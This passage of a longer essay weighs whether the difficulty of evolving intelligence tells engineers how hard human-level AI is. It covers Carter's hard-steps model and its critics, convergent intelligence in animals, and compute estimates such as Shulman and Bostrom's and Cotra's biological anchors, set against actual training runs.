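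Engineers might reach human-level intelligence with a language model, which learns from text that people wrote. That would be weaker evidence about how easily a blind process can find intelligence than if they had succeeded with a program that started with no human examples. And no machine can be direct evidence of how often intelligence evolves on planets, because engineers can exist only where it already has.

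Another selection effect could still distort the evidence. If building human-level machines tended to kill everyone on the planet, most living observers would be on planets where engineers had not yet succeeded, so they would underestimate how easy it was. The machines themselves would be subject to the original bias, because any machine that asked whether engineers could build something like it would find that they had, even if their success had been very unlikely.

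## What does the history of life say about how hard intelligence was to evolve?

Observers always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, but it may have evolved early or late, and its ingredients may have evolved once or many times. When intelligence evolved and how often its ingredients evolved are evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve.

### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared how long humans took to appear on Earth with how long the Earth could support life. Humans appeared almost 5 billion years after the Earth formed. Carter took the Earth's habitable period to be about 10 billion years, the time for which the Sun burns hydrogen steadily. The two periods differ only by a factor of about two, which he found odd because he thought the biology behind the pace of evolution had nothing directly to do with the physics behind the lifetime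 of a star.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, dispute his conclusion but set out his reasoning clearly. Let τ be the average time that evolution would need to produce intelligent observers on a planet like ours if the planet lasted for ever, and let T be the time for which the planet is actually habitable. There are three possibilities:

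1. τ is much shorter than T. Intelligence should then appear early, and we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth.
2. τ is about the same as T. Two unrelated numbers then happen to match, which seemed unlikely to Carter.
3. τ is much longer than T. Most planets then never produce intelligence, but on the few that do, it has to appear before T runs out, and it will probably appear fairly late.

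Carter chose the third. On that view, observers on the few lucky planets should find that they arose late, as we did. If he is right, the evolutionary argument can't rely on one of its premises.

Carter's rejection of the second possibility assumes that unrelated periods of time seldom match. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) tests this on examples such as radioactive decay. Of about 3,000 half-lives in one table, only 38, or just over 1 per cent, are within a factor of ten of one year. The average over three such examples was 2.6 per cent. But half-lives range from tiny fractions of a second to far longer than the age of the universe. The comparison supports Carter only if the time that evolution needs could also have varied this widely, and nobody knows whether it could.

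### Five locks and one hour

Carter suggested that intelligence was improbable because it required a few hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary step that would be expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row with a die. This is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in only a dozen, when the chance is about one in four.

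The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, illustrates how such steps would look to the survivors by imagining people who have to open five locks, one after another, by trying combinations at random. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. With unlimited time, we could guess which lock was which from their opening times. But if everyone has only one hour for all five, and we hear only from people who succeed, the two easiest locks still take about their usual time, while the other three take between a fifth and a quarter of an hour each, on average. About the same amount of time is left over at the end. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an average time of a million years would look no different from these three.

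The mathematics is short. If a step has a small constant chance λ of happening in each unit of time, the chance that it has happened by time t is about λt. If n hard steps must happen in order, the chance that all of them have happened by time t is about

λ₁λ₂…λₙ · tⁿ/n!.

To find the chance that they finished by time t, given that they finished by the end of the habitable period T, we divide this by the same expression with T in place of t. The λs and the n! cancel, leaving

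(t/T)ⁿ.

Suppose that evolution had 5.5 billion years available on Earth and took 4.4 billion, so that t/T is 0.8. The chance of finishing at least this early falls as the number of hard steps rises:

| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing by 4.4 billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 12 | 7% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | about 2 in 10 billion |

Given the dates, the model makes seven hard steps quite believable and twenty hard to believe, and it rules out a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom consider this good news for the evolutionary argument, because without the dates someone might have suspected that the human brain needed hundreds of separate strokes of luck.

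Carter first thought there had been only one or two hard steps. The average time left after the last step is T/(n + 1), so a planet with half its habitable lifetime left suggests a single step. Later climate studies suggested that the brightening Sun will make the Earth too hot for complex life in only about a billion years. Carter therefore raised his estimate to between four and eight steps, with a best fit of five if all our evolution took place on Earth, or six if life began on Mars. The model also predicts that hard steps will be spread fairly evenly over time. Mills and colleagues checked the five candidates that researchers propose most often: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average about 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues accept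 that this makes the model more plausible.

Two complications weaken the limit on the number of steps. The first is that a planet gets only one chance to meet some requirements, such as having a suitable mass. *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, a post on Hanson's blog, calls these "try-once" steps. They can make intelligence much rarer without affecting the dates, because a planet passes or fails them immediately. The second is that disasters can undo a step, a possibility Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) modelled in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. If disasters harm complex life more than simple life, the hard steps should come faster and faster towards the present. Some of the growth in complexity over the past 500 million years might then consist of hard steps that researchers have overlooked. This matters to engineers because brains evolved during roughly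 that period.

### How hard is a hard step?

Because the λs cancel, the dates limit how many hard steps there were but not how hard each one was. If intelligence needed a single hard step, a planet where it evolved would have the same typical history whether that step had one chance in a hundred or one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned this into a calculation. They considered up to four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence. They first assumed that every order of magnitude for a transition's expected waiting time was equally likely, from a few minutes (the doubling time of a fast-growing bacterium) to 10¹⁹ years. They then assessed how well each combination of waiting times fitted the fossil dates, counting only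 histories in which every transition happened before the Earth became uninhabitable.

Very long waiting times fitted well, no matter how long they were, but very short ones fitted badly because a transition that usually takes a million years should not have taken a billion. With three transitions, including intelligence, more than 99 per cent of the final probability fell on combinations of waiting times that gave the Earth less than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence in time.

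Much of this pessimism came from the model's starting assumptions. Before they used any dates, 73 per cent of the probability in the three-transition model already lay on combinations of transition times that gave the Earth less than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence. To put even a tenth of the final probability on combinations that gave intelligence better than a 10 per cent chance, they would have had to assume that every transition has an expected time of at most about 40 billion years. They thought this limit was far too restrictive, since nobody understands how life or complex cells began. That is true today, but better biology could justify such a limit. If chemists found an easy route from simple molecules to a living cell, long waiting times for that step would no longer be credible, whatever the fossils showed.

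The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver reviewed the paper for Inference in *A Lonely Universe*. According to a letter that Inference published in reply, he seemed to accept the low estimate for the Earth but denied that it applied to other planets, because life elsewhere might not go through the same transitions. The biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan had a similar argument earlier. Mayr noted that only one of some 50 billion species on Earth had evolved high intelligence, and Sagan answered that many individually unlikely paths can add up to a likely result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if a much easier path existed, most intelligent beings would have taken it, and we would probably see it in our own past.

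All these estimates assume that we learn nothing from the fact that we exist. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the self-indication assumption (SIA) reverses their result and makes fast transitions much more likely. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises a different argument by the physicist Daniel Whitmire, who reaches a similar conclusion about the origin of life. Carter gives life on Earth a probability of 1 whether or not life starts easily, because we are here to discuss it. Whitmire answers that we should judge a theory by how probable it made the evidence before we had it. On that view, life on Earth favours the theory that life starts easily. Carter's defenders can reply that nobody could have observed an Earth without life.

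### Did oxygen set the pace?

Carter wrote that if intelligence was easy to evolve, it was hard to think of a reason why humans should have taken so long to appear. Mills and colleagues replied in *Science Advances* in 2025 that Earth's history provides several reasons. For most of that history, the planet's environment was unsuitable for humans.

Their main example is oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's level, and the air did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago. Fires in the open air need about 88 per cent, so no earlier species could have built an industry on combustion. On these figures, the Earth has been fit for humans for only the last 9 per cent of its history, so we could hardly have appeared early even if intelligence was easy to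 evolve.

They also question whether the candidate steps were improbable. Biologists often suspect that a trait was hard to evolve if it evolved only once, but a trait may look unique because other lineages that had it died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Algae and plants descend from a cell that took in a photosynthesising bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, compared with half a million species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of them.

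A trait may also be unique because the first species to evolve it prevented others from doing so. The first bacteria to release oxygen may have outcompeted later rivals before those rivals could become efficient. The oxygen they released also destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun. Mills and colleagues suggest that explanations like these might account for all five candidates, in which case there were no hard steps. They call this a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter. If they are right, astronomers should find oxygen-rich atmospheres on many older Earth-like planets.

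Carter had answered the point about oxygen in his 2007 paper by arguing that the oxygen came from living things, so its late rise may itself have been the result of a hard step. He followed the palaeontologist J. William Schopf in suggesting that sexual reproduction led to a greater variety of organisms, whose buried remains kept carbon from recombining with oxygen. Mills and colleagues think it more likely that oxygen had to rise eventually once photosynthesis existed. They concede that if its rise depended on luck, a version of the hard-steps model based on geology would remain viable. They also don't know whether the Earth accumulated oxygen quickly or slowly compared with similar planets. Their account explains why humans did not evolve sooner, but not why oxygen took about as long to build up as the Sun takes to make the Earth uninhabitable.

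Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection by assuming that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve before land vertebrates did. These assumptions made fast transitions more probable. But they still found a probability of over 60 per cent that transitions were so slow that intelligence had less than one chance in a trillion of evolving, because even very slow transitions were compatible with the dates.

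The dispute matters less to an engineer than to an astronomer. If the time available for human intelligence to evolve began 400 million years ago, when there was enough oxygen, and will last another 1.1 billion years, then we arrived in the first third of it. By the same formula, the chance of arriving this early is 27 per cent with one hard step, 7 per cent with two and 2 per cent with three. Carter made a similar calculation and got one or two steps. So if Mills and colleagues are right about oxygen, the dates make a long series of hard steps in the recent history of brains unlikely, but they still allow one step of any difficulty.

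### Intelligence outside our own ancestry

Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages. It is good evidence that the trait was not extremely hard to evolve, because our existence required it only among our own ancestors and so doesn't explain why it also evolved in other lineages.

Octopuses are the most striking case. Shulman and Bostrom report that their last common ancestor with us lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, good memories, visual signals and tool use. Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and some deceive other crows to protect their food stores. A captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket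 of food out of a tube, without being trained to. Biologists later saw wild crows of her species bending twigs, so she may have needed less insight than people first thought. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number, and one review rates them as comparable to the great apes.

These animals make it much less likely that there was a hard step at particular stages in the evolution of intelligence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that human intelligence was extremely hard to evolve, made up of 15 per cent for a hard step before the first nervous systems, 20 per cent for one between those and crow-like abilities, and 15 per cent for one after that. If the animals rule out the middle possibility, 80 percentage points remain, and 30 of them are for a hard step. The probability that human intelligence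 was extremely hard to evolve therefore falls to 37.5 per cent.

Birds and mammals also show how convergence works at the level of cells. Both have circuits in the upper part of the forebrain that process sights and sounds in a similar sequence. In a February 2025 study in *Science*, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues tracked how these circuits develop in chicken, mouse and gecko embryos. The neurons formed in different places and at different times in each animal, and used different genes, so the team concluded that birds and mammals had evolved the circuits separately. In the same issue, Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and colleagues compared the cell types and found that neurons that inhibit others were much alike in birds and mammals, while many of those that excite others had diverged. Similar circuits therefore seem to have evolved twice, but from many of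 the same cell types.

Those shared parts limit what we can conclude from these animals. Shulman and Bostrom compare the case with eyes, which evolved separately in many lineages but always use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and depend on some of the same controlling genes. The last common ancestor of all animals with eyes already had these proteins and genes. Similarly, the worm from which people and octopuses descend may, by extraordinary luck, have had some obscure feature that later made large brains possible.

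The most obvious shared feature is the neuron. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. Some biologists now think they evolved twice, because comb jellies, a group of soft-bodied sea animals, seem to have separated from all other animals very early and have an unusual nervous system. If that is correct, evolving neurons cannot have required extreme luck once there were animals. But neurons may still have evolved only once, and comb jellies may have changed theirs later.

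In his slides, Shulman says the evidence from animals leaves three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are nervous systems. There may be a hard step between the abilities of a crow or chimpanzee and ours. Or the common ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend, and we notice only because we descend from it. We can't tell from the animals which is true, because none of them has reached our level.

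### Would it happen again?

Two palaeontologists made opposite predictions about what would happen if evolution started again. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if the "tape of life" were replayed, the chance of anything like human intelligence evolving would be vanishingly small. His main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a bed of Canadian fossils about 508 million years old that contains many strange animals with no living descendants. Gould thought nobody observing these animals when they were alive could have predicted which lineages would survive. One of the survivors was a small swimming creature that he took to be close to our ancestors.

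Simon Conway Morris had studied many of the same fossils and came to disagree. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected hundreds of examples of convergence, from camera-like eyes in octopuses and people to farming in ants. He argued that organisms have a limited number of good ways to survive, so the same ones evolve repeatedly, and that something like human intelligence was almost bound to appear once complex life existed. He also suspected that life itself might be very rare.

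Biologists can rerun evolution on a small scale with bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain, and his laboratory has been freezing samples of them ever since. All twelve evolved faster growth and larger cells, but only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen is present, after about 31,500 generations. Zachary Blount, a member of the laboratory, restarted that population from its frozen samples. The ability evolved again in some of the reruns, but only in those that began from generation 20,000 or later. It evidently depended on earlier mutations that the other populations did not share.

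So evolution can be repeatable for one trait and depend on luck for another, even in the same flask. The intelligence of crows and octopuses looks repeatable. Human-level intelligence might be either, and Conway Morris's long list of convergences doesn't settle which, because it contains no other species with intelligence like ours.

### Why is there no second human-level species?

Shulman and Bostrom argue that human-level intelligence could be easy to reach from the abilities of a crow or an elephant even though only humans have reached it, because the first species to do so may prevent the others. People have caused mass extinctions and taken over the role of dominant tool user, so other species have little chance of following.

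*Homo sapiens* took roughly 300,000 years to go from its earliest known fossils to cities and aircraft. A second lineage would have come too late unless it reached human-level intelligence within that time. Lineages change over millions of years, so even if the steps to intelligence were quite easy, the gap between the first species and the second would usually be longer than 300,000 years.

Mills and colleagues go further and ask whether humans were ever unique. They quote a review that found no higher mental ability in people that lacked a forerunner in other animals. Neanderthals may have been about as intelligent as we are, and researchers still debate whether our ancestors drove them to extinction. But Neanderthals are only weak evidence of convergence, because they shared most of their evolution with us. If a lucky step a million years ago made large, flexible brains possible, both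 species would have inherited it.

Lineweaver has used isolated land masses to argue that evolution does not tend towards human-like intelligence. Australia, South America and Madagascar were cut off for tens of millions of years before people arrived. None of them produced a species like us in that time, and humans weren't there to prevent it. This is reasonable evidence that the last stretch of evolution to human-like intelligence is not quick or automatic, but not that it needs extraordinary luck. A step that usually takes 200 million years would not happen on most isolated continents, but a planet would usually have enough time for it.

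### What an engineer can skip

The steps that were hardest for life may not matter to someone building a machine. Carter's original list contained only two steps: the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". An engineer can ignore the first, along with photosynthesis, complex cells and sex. Even if each of these had a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening on a planet like ours, designing a mind would be no harder.

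There may be exceptions. Shulman and Bostrom mention a claim by the computer scientist Eric Baum that the way genomes are organised is useful for finding good designs. If so, some of the progress towards intelligence came before brains existed. Hannun (2021) suggests in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* that people who want to evolve minds in a computer should start with something like the first large multicellular organisms. These took about 3.5 billion years to appear, and far more complicated animals followed soon afterwards. They were also simple enough for us to understand much of how they worked. Hannun based the estimates of complexity on his own judgement, so this is only a rough guide.

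The evolution of neurons is the first remaining step that an engineer might have to worry about. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons well but could still leave out something important. Artificial neural networks use much cruder units than these models, and their success suggests that machines can perform a wide range of tasks without most of a neuron's detail.

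The design of the whole nervous system could be a bigger problem. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case where nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, few of the designs can evolve into human-level brains, and the first design to appear crowds out the rest. Evolution would then reach a dead end on most planets. We would see no sign of this in our own history, because we can only descend from a design that worked. Engineers could reach a dead end too, though they can abandon a failed approach more easily than evolution can.

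The last candidate for a hard step is whatever separates us from chimpanzees. Our ancestors parted from theirs about 6 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom conclude from the hard-steps model that at most one hard step is likely to have happened since then. If there were seven hard steps and the last was recent, the other six should be scattered at random over the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of those six falls within the past 6 million years is under 1 per cent, while the chance that at least one falls within the 560 million years since our common ancestor with the octopus is about 56 per cent.

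Brain size is a poor candidate for that one recent step. In 2009 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. Language is a better candidate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe a theory that language depends on a single operation, which combines two items into a unit that can itself be combined with others, without limit. If that operation needed several genetic changes that were useless on their own, its evolution could have been extremely improbable. Other researchers think language evolved gradually, with each improvement useful in itself, much as the eye did.

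Engineers have bypassed this step, if it was one, by training language models on human text. The models produce and interpret nested sentences fluently, so engineers do not have to find language by blind search.

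## How much computing would repeat evolution, and did such estimates give the right dates?

Engineers used human text as a shortcut to language. The argument from evolutionary algorithms instead assumes that they will breed programs until one becomes intelligent, which would require computers fast enough to repeat hundreds of millions of years of selection within a human timescale.

These estimates are measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a task is measured in FLOP and the speed of a computer in FLOP per second, so a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second finishes a task of 10¹⁸ FLOP in 1,000 seconds. The two measures are easy to confuse because many writers abbreviate the speed as FLOPS and the total as FLOPs.

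### A world of insects

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing speed that engineers would need to repeat evolution. They counted neurons instead of animals because testing candidates usually takes more computing than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm. Testing a simulated animal's intelligence requires simulating its brain as it grows, learns and thinks. The estimate leaves out the about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells alive today because they have no neurons.

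Insects account for most of the neurons in the total. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and Shulman and Bostrom gave each one 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has, which comes to 10²⁴. They considered 100,000 generous because most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand, although an ant has 250,000 and a honeybee almost a million. They multiplied the total by ten to allow for birds, mammals, small sea creatures and other animals, which gave 10²⁵. Humans add little, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

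A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second of the neuron's life. To fit a billion years into one year, engineers would have to run it a billion times faster than life. The speed is therefore

10²⁵ neurons × 1,000 FLOP per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP per second.

The estimate changes enormously with the simulation's level of detail. Shulman and Bostrom give the computing needed for four kinds of model, and the last column of this table shows the result of the same multiplication for each.

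| Model | FLOP per second for one neuron | Speed needed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Treats groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Realistic electrical activity | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Divides each neuron into many parts | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one is about 1,000 times too low. It would be right only if simulating a neuron took a thousandth of a FLOP per second, far less than any model they mention requires.

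The difference affects their conclusion that a century of progress in computing would not be enough. The fastest computer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, performed about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would multiply speed by about 10¹⁵, from 10¹⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP per second. That would just about reach the low end of the printed range, contrary to their conclusion, but it would fall short of the corrected figure of 10³⁴, as they say.

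### The evolution anchor

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) estimated how much total computation, rather than what computing speed, engineers would need to train "transformative AI" (TAI) with the methods of 2020. TAI means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since nobody knew how much computation this would take, she used several quantities from biology as reference points, or "anchors". The largest was all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons.

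She put the first neurons about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For the typical ancestor she used a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumed that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, each performing about 10,000 FLOP per second. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, and the total is

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts this anchor at 10⁴⁵, but her report gives 10⁴¹.

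Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is a speed, 10³⁷ FLOP per second. Over a year, that comes to about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, or 3,000 times Cotra's figure. A nematode of the best-studied species has 302 neurons, so the worms in Cotra's estimate have about 3 × 10²³ neurons in total, each needing roughly 33 FLOP per second. Shulman and Bostrom assume about 30 times as many neurons and 30 times as much computing for each one. They also assume a longer stretch of time, which accounts for the rest of the difference.

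*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that a figure made up mostly of nematodes is meaningless, because what individual worms compute has no bearing on how humans evolved. This is a little unfair to Cotra, who used the worms to stand in for our early ancestors. But our ancestors had become fish by about 500 million years ago, and there were never 10²¹ fish, so her total is probably too high as a count of the brains that led to ours.

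In other ways the estimate may be too low, because it leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' environment. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* is about this omission. A home video game console of the late 1970s carried out a few hundred thousand instructions per second, far more than the 10,000 FLOP per second that Cotra allows for a worm's brain. If every worm needed its own world, even one as crude as an early video game, the worlds would take more computing than the brains. One reply in the same discussion is that the programs could play fairly simple games for an enormously long time, with no elaborate physical world. Cotra notes that simulating the DNA of very simple ancestors might take more computing than simulating their few neurons.

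Both estimates also count the animals on only one planet. If only one in a million planets with life produces intelligence, Cotra's total rises to 10⁴⁷. Shulman and Bostrom note the same omission in a calculation by Eric Baum, who put the number of creatures that have ever lived at between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰.

### One brain and one lifetime

Hannun compared the nearly four billion years of evolution with the few years in which a child becomes remarkably intelligent, and got a ratio of about 10⁹. He concluded that researchers should put more computing into artificial evolution. He acknowledged that learning during a lifetime may be "smart" and evolution "dumb", so a year of evolution may not achieve as much as a year of learning. But he thought the ratio was so large that evolution still deserved a bigger share of the computing.

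His ratio compares times, so a comparison of computation also needs an estimate of how much computing a single brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, the philosopher who defends SIA, made one in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. That makes very roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software.

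Cotra also used 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain. At that rate, a brain would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in the first 32 years of life, which is about a billion seconds. Her figure for evolution is 10¹⁷ times as large, with a factor of ten million from the longer time and a factor of ten billion from the number of animals alive at once.

She doubted that engineers could train a transformative system with as little computation as a human lifetime involves, because programs seemed to need far more experience than people do. OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had needed 10,000 lifetimes of practice. She settled on a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP for this anchor, both to allow for this inefficiency and because companies could already afford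 the smallest amounts of computation but had not produced such a system.

Cotra put most weight on three further estimates, which assume that engineers will scale up ordinary neural networks. They use the formula

total FLOP = F × H × N.

F is the computation the network performs for each second a person would spend thinking. She set it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected human designs to be less efficient. N is the number of training examples, which she calculated from the number of weights using past experience with neural networks. H is the "horizon", the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the network better or worse. The horizon is very short for a program learning to finish sentences, but one learning to run a company might need a year of experience for each example.

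With middle values for H of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about one year, she got totals of 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP. The wide range comes almost entirely from H, which she called her biggest source of uncertainty.

### What training runs have used

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025. All the figures in this table are totals.

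| Computation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar, 2019 | 10²³ |
| One human brain, birth to age 32 | 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, after her adjustments | 10²⁸ |
| Cotra's neural networks, short horizon | 10³¹ |
| Cotra's neural networks, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Cotra's neural networks, long horizon | 10³⁸ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ |
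| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons, run for one year | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |

Grok 4's training took about 500 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 32 years. But the animals in Cotra's evolution anchor would perform as much computation as Grok 4's training did in only 50 seconds, and nobody has come close to repeating evolution.

People who think that language models already have general intelligence can conclude that engineers didn't need to repeat evolution to produce it. Critics who deny that the models think will reject this conclusion, but they can still agree that the models do things that only products of evolution could do in nature, such as writing programs and solving olympiad problems. Shulman and Bostrom had said that clever engineering might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of computation compared with natural selection, and that they had no good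 basis for choosing among these figures. Training Grok 4 took over 14 orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra's anchor. This gap doesn't measure the saving Shulman and Bostrom had in mind, because they were thinking of better ways to breed programs, and Grok 4's makers didn't breed it.

GPT-3's makers used calculus to adjust its weights and trained it largely on text written by people. The training figures leave out the work of writing that text. At one token per second, a single person would take about 10,000 years to write the 300 billion tokens used in training. If the writer's brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it would perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, roughly a thousand times what it took to train GPT-3. This estimate excludes everything the writers had learned beforehand and the evolution of their brains.

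### Is evolution the wrong comparison?

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that engineers would not get there by anything like evolution. He was careful to define the analogy he rejected. It has three parts:

1. Engineers run an outer algorithm that automatically searches for an inner one, as evolution searched for the human brain.
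2. The outer algorithm does the real design work, and people look at the result without knowing how it operates.
3. The inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, without further help from the outer one. A person who hears a hard question doesn't need to wait for natural selection to improve her descendants.

Byrnes accepted that any two of these might be true of a future AGI, but thought it unlikely that all three would be. One reason was that engineers have often imitated nature, but they designed aeroplanes and robots rather than evolving them, and people invented every successful learning method by hand. Another was that automatic search works best for programs that take little computing to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning method rests on a few simple principles but may take weeks to run on a supercomputer, and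 an automatic search for one would have to run it again and again.

He preferred to compare the human genome with the code that engineers write, and a person's lifetime of learning with the training of a network. Engineers then take evolution's place, and he called this "intelligent design, not evolution."

Language models partly fit the comparison Byrnes preferred, because people designed the training method and the general layout of the network. But they also nearly have all three parts of the analogy he rejected: training finds the network's inner workings, nobody knows in detail what they are, and the weights normally stay fixed while the model answers. Byrnes knew this, but he did not think a system like GPT-3 would be enough for AGI, because he expected an AGI to keep learning while it worked on a problem, as people do. His prediction will have failed if a language model with fixed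 weights reaches human level.

His case is a strong reason to drop the argument from evolutionary algorithms as a description of what engineers will do. It doesn't refute the argument from problem difficulty, which doesn't depend on any particular method. But it does weaken that argument somewhat, because if engineers search in a completely different way, the difficulty of evolution's search is weaker evidence about the difficulty of theirs.

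The size of the human genome may still be informative whatever method engineers use. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, less than a feature film, and that includes the starting design for a brain that can learn nearly anything. Cotra also used genome size as an anchor, and got a median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP by assuming that a model would need only as many learned numbers as the genome has bytes. She was sceptical of this anchor because a small design can still be very hard to find. A mouse's genome is about the same size as ours, and by the same reasoning about $2 million should have been enough in 2020 to train a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, but nobody had such a model despite various attempts.

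Scaruffi (2018) argues in *Intelligence is not Artificial* that every machine indirectly uses the millions of years of evolution that produced its makers. He therefore rejects the popular claim that engineers have outdone evolution because a machine learned in a few years what took nature millions, such as recognising a cat. He adds that technology would stop developing if all humans died tomorrow.

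Scaruffi is right about the history, and training on human text makes his point stronger than it was in 2018. But his point doesn't make a machine harder to build, because engineers don't have to repeat what evolution has already done. It also doesn't support his conclusion that the engineer is intelligent and the machine isn't. Parents and teachers also pass on what evolution and culture gave them, and we still regard children's intelligence as their own.

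Because of this inheritance, a success would show only that intelligent beings with a library of their own writing can build another intelligence. That is enough for Moravec's and Chalmers's arguments, which assume human engineers. A success would not show that a blind search could do the same with a feasible amount of computing.

### Moravec's dates

In 1976 Moravec said only "in short order", but he later gave dates. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that a human brain was equivalent to about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In 1998 he raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ and predicted that cheap machines would reach it in the 2020s.

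He based these figures on the human retina, not on evolution. He estimated that a robot needs about 10⁹ operations per second to do what the retina does, and multiplied that by roughly 100,000 because the brain is about that many times as large as the retina.

His hardware forecasts were good. By 2008 the fastest supercomputer performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and by 2022 a video game graphics card costing about $1,600 came close to 10¹⁴. But passing the speed of a brain did not bring the supercomputers of 2008 any closer to thinking like people.

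Engineers needed more than fast computers. If the K computer had run at full speed for a year in 2012, it would have performed about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 eight years later. But nobody could have trained GPT-3 on it in 2012, because researchers didn't invent the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses, until 2017. Few people would have believed, either, that predicting the next word justified using so much computing. Moravec could use an estimate of the brain's speed to predict when the hardware would be ready, but not when researchers would know how to use it.

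### Cotra's date

Cotra combined her anchors with forecasts of how fast computing would become cheaper, how much companies would spend and how quickly algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that she gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031. She gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the early 2050s, and in 2022 she brought that date forward to about 2040.

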